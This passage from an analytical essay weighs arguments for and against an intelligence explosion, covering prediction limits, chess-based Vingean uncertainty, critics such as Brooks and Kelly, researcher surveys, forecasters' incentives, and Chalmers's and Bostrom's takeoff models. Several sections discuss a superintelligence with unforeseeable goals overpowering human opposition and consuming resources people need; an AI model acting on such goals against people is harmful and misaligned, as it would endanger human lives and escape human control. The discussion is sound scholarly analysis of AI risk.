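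Deutsch partly follows this rule himself. When Walker asked about a page in his book on people conquering ageing within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch answered that if he had put a time limit on it, he had made a prophecy and should not have. But in the same interview he praised a Soviet-era book that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, because its author had explained why the system could not survive. The union broke up in 1991. New ideas surely affected how and when it fell, so Deutsch seems to allow that a good explanation can sometimes support a forecast about a society that is still developing new ideas.

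Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a fault in Popper's second step. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet, which doesn't imply that every discovery will come as a surprise. A professor could use the same reasoning to tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. But that doesn't prove that the exam will include any questions they can't answer.

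The same article mentions in passing that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. This point is more useful for AI forecasts because it distinguishes knowing that someone will solve a problem from knowing the solution. The biologists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 could not have written down the three billion letters of the human genome, but they planned to have them within fifteen years and announced the finished sequence in 2003. They could plan this because they had a method that worked and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. Nobody in 1900 had a method for getting power out of atoms. A forecast of superintelligence is better supported if engineers can reach it by extending existing methods, and Popper's argument is most damaging if they need an idea that nobody has had.

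### A machine nobody knows how to build

*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) responded to several Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. "We have no idea how to create such machines", Newport wrote. He thinks that building them would take many new ideas and that simply scaling up language models would not be nearly enough. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid the technical questions.

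Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, developed the same thought into a full argument in a 2026 video. Forecasts of extinction assume that AI will become smarter than people, which forecasters expect to happen through recursive self-improvement. But nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than people. If people knew, she argues, they would have done it already. She concludes that the forecast is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

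Häggström (2026), a mathematician who does research at the same institute, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that Hattiangadi's argument proves too much. The only fact it uses about superhuman AI is that nobody has built it, so Häggström argues that it would also justify dismissing every other uninvented technology. It would even justify dismissing economists' growth forecasts, since economists expect most growth to come from new and better technology.

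Häggström's most specific example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to atoms as a source of power was talking "moonshine". The next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of nuclear weapons. Nobody had built one, so by Hattiangadi's standard the warning had no rational basis, which Häggström calls "a crazy position to take".

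He is right about the argument as she states it. One of its steps is also false, because people often know how to do something long before they do it. By 1939 physicists understood in outline how an atomic bomb might work, but making one took six more years and an enormous industrial effort.

But Häggström's examples support forecasts of superintelligence less than they first seem to. An economist's growth forecast doesn't depend on any particular invention, because if one fails to appear, others may take its place. And physicists knew much more in 1939 than in 1933. Szilard's original idea needed an element whose atoms would release more neutrons than they absorbed, and he did not know of one. By the time of the letter, experimenters had split uranium atoms with neutrons and found that this released further neutrons. The 1939 warning therefore rested on a mechanism that people had measured,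 which a warning in 1933 could not have done.

A more modest version of Hattiangadi's argument still holds. If self-improving AI lacks a decisive step, as nuclear power did in 1933, then nobody is justified in saying that superintelligence will probably arrive by 2030. Rutherford's mistake shows why it would still be rash to rule out its arrival by then. Häggström refers readers to the technical literature on automated AI research to judge how close self-improving AI is.

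Hattiangadi's demand for the exact operations is also stricter than the standard engineers normally meet. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had a procedure for finding good moves, but they could not have listed the moves that would beat Kasparov, or they could have beaten him themselves.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The main reply to the charge of inconsistency starts from this fact about Deep Blue. It is usually called Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge's trouble in writing about minds better than his own. He once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

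Two pages on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, address this objection. *Event Horizon Thesis* points out that people who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve could foresee the result, even if only an equally smart mind could foresee its every action. *Vingean uncertainty* says that an observer facing a sufficiently intelligent agent should be less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

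Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but you can be confident of reaching the airport, provided you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, drives competently and knows the city.

Someone can be ignorant of every step and still be sure of the result. To show how, LessWrong compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves. On every turn you have the same expectations about each player's next move, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

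Suppose the outcome of a chess game depends on ten positions, in each of which two moves look equally good to you but only one is sound. You give each move a probability of 50%, whichever player you are watching. Deep Blue plays the sound move every time, while RandomBlue plays all ten with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. A move that surprises you probably has a merit you missed if Deep Blue played it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

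Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. If one player's rating is $D$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

With a lead of 400 points, $10^{-D/400}$ is 0.1, so the expected score is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 isn't quite a 91% chance of winning, because draws count as half a win, so 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games give the same total as 91 wins and 9 losses. But we can calculate the expected score without knowing anything about openings, plans or moves.

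So a forecaster can say, without contradiction, that a superintelligence would get its way against human opposition and that nobody can say how.

### Where chess is a poor guide

Chess ratings work because they summarise the results of many games. *Chess and Informatics* traces the contest between people and machines over several decades. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978, and he won the bet with a 4.5–1.5 victory. Ten years later a program beat a grandmaster in a match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, or 0.58 points per game, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only about 58 rating points. No superintelligence has competed with people at running an economy or fighting a war, so there are no results from which to estimate whether its lead would be closer to 58 points or 800.

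Chess also has fixed rules, and changing them can erase a player's advantage. In 1998 Kasparov beat the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. A month later they played a match in which both could consult computers, and it ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed the tie to the computers, which he said had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. People facing a superintelligence might likewise have powerful AI of their own, or might be able to switch it off before a contest had properly begun.

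Also, a smarter player can do better only if better play is possible. LessWrong makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no superintelligence could beat a child who plays carefully. This limits how far a forecaster can rely on Vingean uncertainty. If a critic says that building factories takes years, the forecaster can fairly reply that a superintelligence might find a faster way that nobody has thought of. But that reply assumes a faster way exists, which the machine's intelligence can't guarantee.

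Some limits on prediction come from physics. AI Impacts uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 240 million. An initial error the size of an atom has then grown as large as the disks, and nobody can predict the ball's path any further, however intelligent they are. A player with flippers can still keep the ball in play by looking again after each bounce. A superintelligence's power to steer a chaotic world would depend on how often it could act and how quickly it could see the results.

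*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the Vietnam War as an example of intelligence failing to bring success. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, brought in brilliant young analysts known as the Whiz Kids. According to the records, the planners reasoned carefully at every step, but the outcome was a catastrophe. They had no reliable way to measure their progress, whereas a chess player can count the pieces. The case is weaker evidence about what a very large lead in intelligence could achieve, because there is no reason to think the Whiz Kids were much cleverer than their opponents.

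The most important difference is that everyone knows what a chess player wants, but nobody knows as much about what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game only because he understands Kasparov's goals.

### From ignorance to doom or paradise

A passenger on the way to the airport knows where the car will end up and lacks only details, such as which turns it will make. A passenger in a stranger's car who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't tell where the car will end up. Someone moving to a foreign city may know exactly where they are going and still not know whether it will be a good place to live.

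People could be ignorant about superintelligence in each of these ways. They might not know which technologies it would invent, or whether it would leave them in charge of anything. Even if they knew that machines would run the economy, they might not know whether most people would be better or worse off. Vingean uncertainty explains how someone can be ignorant of the details and still foresee the outcome. To call that outcome paradise or doom, a forecaster also has to know the machine's goals and how achieving them would affect people.

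Ignorance can contribute to a confident forecast when combined with some knowledge. Nobody can say which ticket will win a lottery, but each buyer can be almost certain of losing because they know that there are millions of tickets and that the draw is fair. One common argument for extinction has the same form. Its premise is that very few of the goals a mind might have include human welfare, so a superintelligence whose goals nobody can foresee will almost certainly have other goals. Nearly any goal takes energy and materials, so the machine will use up what people need to live.

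This argument depends on the premise that all possible goals are equally likely, or at least that the odds don't heavily favour goals that are good for people. Suppose there are a million possible goals, of which a thousand are good for people. If the machine is equally likely to have any of them, the chance of a good one is one in a thousand. If training makes each good goal a thousand times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about one half. Barnett and his co-authors disputed this premise by arguing that today's AIs behave in recognisably human ways. Cook's comparison with ants also depends on the premise, which doesn't follow from the claim that a superintelligence's goals are beyond our understanding.

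The step about energy and materials depends less on knowing the goal. In an example from LessWrong, people find a giant alien machine. They could work out from its pipes and superconducting cables that it moves energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Bostrom's prediction of a sphere expanding into space was of this kind. It assumes that more energy and matter would serve the machine's goals, and that nothing stops the machine from collecting them.

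Forecasts of paradise need different premises. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. If so, predicting the future would largely mean working out who would build the machine and what they cared about. If the builders also wanted everyone to flourish, and the machine were powerful enough to arrange it, paradise would follow. Bostrom recognized that the machine's intelligence would not guarantee any of this. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine.

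Without premises like these, ignorance gives us no reason to favour paradise or doom, or to treat them as equally likely. Someone who divides their credence evenly between paradise and extinction will give each 50%. If they add a third possibility, in which life goes on much as before, and divide their credence evenly again, each will get 33%. Their estimates will have changed even though they have learned nothing about superintelligence.

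## The objection that the forecasters have not built such machines

Critics who raise this objection usually mean that many of the forecasters have never built any AI. They can't just mean superintelligence, which nobody has built, including the critics. Some conclude that the forecasters don't deserve trust, while others conclude that the forecasts leave out practical constraints that anyone who had built AI systems would know about. The claim about constraints is more useful because anyone can check it against the evidence, regardless of who made it.

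### What a robot builder noticed

Rodney Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that he had always thought human-like AI was possible in principle but much further off than most pundits claimed.

One mistake is to infer general competence from a single performance. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could only label the photo. Another mistake is to assume that growth will stay exponential. Brooks once showed sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate a 2017 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best one held 128, because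 customers stopped wanting more once an iPod could hold their whole music collection.

Brooks also thought software people badly underestimate how slowly the physical world changes. He had seen factory computers still running a version of Windows from 1990, and the US Air Force expected to fly bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. New hardware is expensive compared with new code, which costs almost nothing to release.

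This objection is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence to remake industry in a week, but much weaker against the prediction of an intelligence explosion in software, for the reason Brooks himself gives. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a company can use an improved AI in the next round of research almost at once. AI research could therefore accelerate rapidly even if factories changed as slowly as Brooks says.

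Some of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. In 2017 no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this to show how far machines were from improving themselves. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's figures in Chan and colleagues, AI systems were writing over 80% of the code the company approved. His warning about performance and competence has held up better. The same paper reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

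Brooks's best point is that people treat future AI as what he calls magic. If Isaac Newton saw an iPhone, he could not explain it, so he would not know its limits. He might think it could turn lead into gold, and he would not guess that it needed charging. When Brooks doubts claims about future AI, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which, as he says, is not an argument. His complaint is fair against anyone who answers every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it.

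He is less convincing when he says that people will have time to adapt. He expects merely grumpy machines first, then more belligerent ones, and only after those any that want to destroy us. But an intelligence explosion would squeeze those stages into a short time, so his argument can reassure only people who already doubt that there will be an explosion.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as faster hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by then.

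Their main reason was the "complexity brake", the idea that each further step in understanding a natural system takes more specialised knowledge and a more complicated theory. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrast a computer, with its billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where evolution has shaped each structure for a particular job. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect scan of the parts would not show how each part behaves.

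Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. More substantially, he argued that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times, because the genome, which holds the brain's design, is far too small to describe trillions of separately designed structures. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes.

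That is a good reply to the claim that every structure has its own design, but a short recipe can still be very hard to understand. Brooks gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists had known its full wiring diagram for about thirty years when he wrote, but the project to simulate it was, by its own account, not yet halfway done.

Allen and Greaves may well have been right about brain science, but they overestimated how much it would hold back AI. Engineers took the third route and built systems that learn from data, without first understanding how the brain produces a sentence. Allen and Greaves also thought AI research was unlikely to speed up, but Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks that take seconds. The brake could still apply to AI research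 itself if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a broader argument in 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells themselves. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run fast only because they leave things out, so people have to check them against the real thing.

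Kelly (2017) extended this to Good's loop, arguing that a machine could not invent a smarter successor by thinking alone, because inventing a better mind also takes data, experiments, and trial and error. He also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI rises by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. Kelly pointed out that, on this account, the effort grows exponentially while intelligence rises one level at a time.

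*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the original post, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a superintelligence could choose better ones and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. It might learn from ten experiments what people learn from a thousand. People have also missed discoveries they already had the means to make. The ancient Egyptians could have made a hot-air balloon, but apparently nobody flew one until 1783.

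A little arithmetic shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a research project spends a share $w$ of its time waiting for experiments and the rest thinking. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster and better choices cut the waiting by a factor of $e$, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{e} + \dfrac{1-w}{s}}$$

If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought can only double its speed, as Kelly argues. But if the machine also needs only a tenth of the experiments, the project can go up to twenty times faster. The speedup therefore depends on $e$, the fraction of the experiments the machine still needs, which neither Kelly nor his critic measures.

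Work on proteins provides a partial test of the scenario Kelly was mocking, in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and orders the parts for nanotechnology by post. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the related problem of predicting the shapes of natural proteins. It could predict in minutes or hours a structure that laboratories had often taken months or years to determine. However, it had learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and it did not lead to the nanotechnology in the scenario.

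### Prophets and people in robes

The argument that nobody should trust the forecasters appears most openly in a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave to web developers in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He first set out the premises he found in Bostrom's book and granted that they are not silly. The premises are that minds exist, that they are made of ordinary matter, and that no law of physics caps intelligence at our level. He said the cleverest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that we don't know how to find out.

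Cegłowski then offered what he called inside arguments, which dealt with the reasoning, and an outside argument, which dealt with the believers. One inside argument was that a machine might need something like a childhood, with years of contact with the world, before it could do much. For the outside argument, he imagined people in robes coming to your door and saying that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years. Even if you talked for an hour and couldn't find a flaw in their case, he argued, you should conclude from their robes and remote compound that they were a cult. He thought singularity believers had similar warning signs, including grandiosity and a God they planned to build themselves.

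Other critics also compare belief in the singularity to religion. Brooks called it a "techno religion" whose followers await salvation in 2029, "as it has been written". Kelly compared believers to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose members waited for wartime aircraft to return with more goods, though he admitted that he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity was above zero. Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father, who died of a heart attack at 57, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest in future technology to that death.

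Grief might well explain why someone wants a forecast to be true, but it has no bearing on whether it is. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. He was right about the hot, dense beginning, and physicists accepted it after radio astronomers found its leftover radiation in the 1960s. Cegłowski's rule is most useful to people who can't judge an argument for themselves, since anyone who can judge it has better evidence than its proponents' appearance.

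### What the forecasters had built

The charge of inexperience fits some of the best-known forecasters and not others.

| Forecaster | Working life | AI systems built |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Statistician and codebreaker who worked with some of the first electronic computers | No machine of the kind he described |
| Vinge | Taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State; novelist | None that he was known for |
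| Kurzweil | Inventor who founded several companies and joined Google in 2012 | Software that read print in almost any font, a reading machine for blind people, speech recognition |
| Bostrom | Academic philosopher who also studied physics and computational neuroscience | None |
| Yudkowsky | Self-taught theorist who co-founded an institute in 2000, at first with the aim of building AI | No working AI |

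The objection fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky best. It doesn't fit Kurzweil, who is an inventor, yet Brooks, Allen and Greaves aimed much of their criticism at his kind of forecast. Building things evidently didn't keep him from extrapolating trends too far. Technical experience doesn't produce agreement either. Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, wrote that "as somebody who does AI research" he thought the notion of an intelligence explosion made no sense, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. Some critics also lack that experience, including Kelly, who gave the objection about experiments its most memorable form and was a magazine editor.

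Rejecting an argument because of who made it is the *ad hominem* fallacy, so Good's being a statistician and Kelly's being an editor don't weaken their reasoning. But people often ask us to accept a forecast on their word, and then it is reasonable to ask how much we should trust their judgment.

How much a forecaster's testimony should count depends on how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose you give an intelligence explosion a 10% chance, and someone well informed tells you that one is coming. If they would say so with probability 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false, the odds in its favour triple, and your credence should rise to 25%. If enthusiasm, faith or salary would lead them to say it with probability 80% even if it were false, your credence should rise only to about 11%. Inexperience lowers the value of testimony in the same way, because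 people who can't tell a true forecast from a false one are about equally likely to repeat either.

### What AI researchers believe

If experience matters, AI researchers are the obvious people to ask. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most of them still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI institute that Allen had founded, published a survey to show that experts were not worried. He asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected people to achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

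The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered that Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. They also rejected his reading of the answer "more than twenty-five years", because a researcher who expected superintelligence in thirty years had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in five hundred, and many people worry about things thirty years away. The survey did show that few leading researchers expected superintelligence by 2041.

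In late 2023, AI Impacts asked about the intelligence explosion in a much larger survey. It wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those it reached. Some were given a version of Good's argument, which held that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right, but only about three in ten called it likely, so the typical respondent put its chances at about even.

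These figures are rough. The 85% who did not reply may have thought differently, and the answers to other questions depended heavily on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* it reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. The forecast for occupations was also 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

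In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a judgement about policy, and someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance might favour slowing down because of the stakes.

### When the builders make the forecast

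By 2026 many of the people forecasting an intelligence explosion were building the systems that might produce one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that automated research will speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories said it was hard to predict how large the acceleration would be, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it.

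Pachocki also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, with Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. The objection that forecasters have never built anything does not apply to this group. They also list obstacles to progress, including diminishing returns, which is close to Allen and Greaves's brake, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more, which is similar to Kelly's objection. They think AI could overcome these obstacles, but describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

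The employees' signatures are weaker evidence than 1,171 independent opinions would be, because colleagues read the same internal results and talk to one another, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs at these companies.

Staff at AI companies also have money at stake. Forecasts of explosive progress imply that the companies that own the leading systems will become enormously valuable, and many employees hold shares or options. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suggestion that marketing may partly motivate some of the boldest claims.

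Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers may have seen more of what the newest systems could do, or their work, colleagues and shares may have made them too ready to believe in explosive growth. The interviews can't separate these explanations, because the company researchers have both inside knowledge and a personal stake.

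A warning is more likely to be sincere if the person giving it loses money by doing so. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after several months there and three years at OpenAI, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race to superintelligence. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that he gave up stock options to do it. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

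The motives of company leaders are harder to judge. Several AI chief executives called for a slowdown soon after Coxon resigned, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* describes. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". A slowdown would reduce the leading companies' sales, but it might also protect their lead by holding back their rivals.

Critics have interests too. Brooks was selling robots when he debated the future with Kurzweil in *Biocomputation*. Chollet later co-founded an AI company that is pursuing a different approach from the large language models behind most recent forecasts. Barnett and his co-authors have an interest in defending Mechanize. In a 2018 paper reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*, Seth Baum argued that AI companies could profit by spreading doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, although he thought most of the scepticism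 up to then was honest. Charities that work on AI risk have the opposite incentive, because they raise money more easily when donors are frightened.

Nearly everyone with relevant knowledge has some stake in the matter, so discounting testimony from people with a stake leaves little to go on except the evidence itself. AI companies hold much of that evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how much of their research AI systems do and how fast those systems are improving, so that outsiders would no longer have to rely on the builders' claims.

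## The case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously

In 2010, David Chalmers set out Good's forecast as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. Readers can judge an argument with every step written out without trusting its author. Chalmers thought academics had neglected the idea of an intelligence explosion, perhaps because it seemed so speculative. He did not claim that the argument was decisive.

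### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he places as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. He argues:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
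4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if a defeater could be anything that prevents superintelligence, his claim would be true by definition.

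Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a physical system that engineers could in principle simulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers doubt that such a machine would really understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers sets this doubt aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world either way.

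The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can improve. Parents create human-level intelligence, but they can't refine the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy cleverer than the original. But people can usually improve programs and learning algorithms, and the leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning.

The third premise is Good's loop, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations they are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers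 called this thesis the key issue in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked it on the grounds that ideas get harder to find.

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability between people can make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. This support is thin because Konrad Zuse and others were designing computers independently around the same time, so the invention owed much to what engineers already knew. The comparison also covers only one step, and the thesis has to hold for many in a row.

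The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. A 10% gain on one scale might be a 1% gain on another, and Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on the first and fail on the second. He therefore offers a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as doing science. If the second ability did not rise, programming ability could explode without much effect on the world.

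None of this gives a date, because the thesis is about generations of machines, which could vary in length. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at a week each, but 490 years at a decade each. Chalmers got "soon after" by adding a premise that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. He simply stipulated "within centuries", and he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. A person can therefore accept his whole argument while rejecting every date that Vinge or Kurzweil gave.

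### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offered a formula for the speed:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, gives his three scenarios for how quickly human-level AI could become superintelligent. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

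Once a machine does the work of improving itself, effort rises with its intelligence, and the outcome depends on what happens to the difficulty. Suppose the machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence $I$, and the difficulty is proportional to $I^p$. With suitable units,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^{\,1-p}$$

The table starts each case at an intelligence of 1, growing at first by one unit a year.

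| Difficulty as intelligence rises | $p$ | Intelligence after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | −1 | Infinite after one year |
| Stays constant | 0 | 148 |
| Rises with the square root | ½ | 12 |
| Rises in proportion | 1 | 6 |

The last row is the case that Benthall used against Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). If improvements get harder as fast as the machine gets smarter, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Bostrom did mention rising difficulty, contrary to Benthall's complaint. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes the page on which Bostrom said that difficulty would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Bostrom also described his equations as "intended for illustration only".

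Benthall has a better argument about prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A machine can't calculate more accurately than perfectly, or faster than its hardware allows, so beyond some point it needs new data and hardware to improve, and it can't get either just by rewriting its own code. This establishes a limit on purely internal improvement, but not whether existing systems are close to it.

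To use the formula for forecasting, researchers would have to measure effort separately from its results. A LessWrong post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, objects that Bostrom defines effort only through the rate of improvement and the difficulty. On that definition, the formula is true of every possible history and cannot be used to predict anything. Researchers could instead count the hours people work and the computing power they use on experiments, and add the machines' labour as the hours of human work it replaces. They would also need to measure improvement, for example by how much less computation it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. They could then estimate the difficulty as the effort each further improvement takes, and see whether it is rising.

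Commenters in the reading group saw the same gap. In *Superintelligence 6*, one asked how much Bostrom expected effort to grow, and when the machine would start contributing more to its own improvement than people do. The commenter pointed out that effort on ordinary projects increases all the time, and those projects don't take over the world.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about investment: if an AI works on improving itself, how much further improvement does each gain make possible?

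He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring $k$ to 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth depends on the delay as well as on $k$, and the delays for an AI also vary, since it can use better code at once but has to wait for a new chip factory.

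Yudkowsky described three positions on the AI version of $k$:

- Well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, a million units of work might bring a return of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units would add about three millionths to it.
- Slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a growing world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who still expected the economy to end up doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.
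- Far above 1, with short delays, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky holds this view himself.

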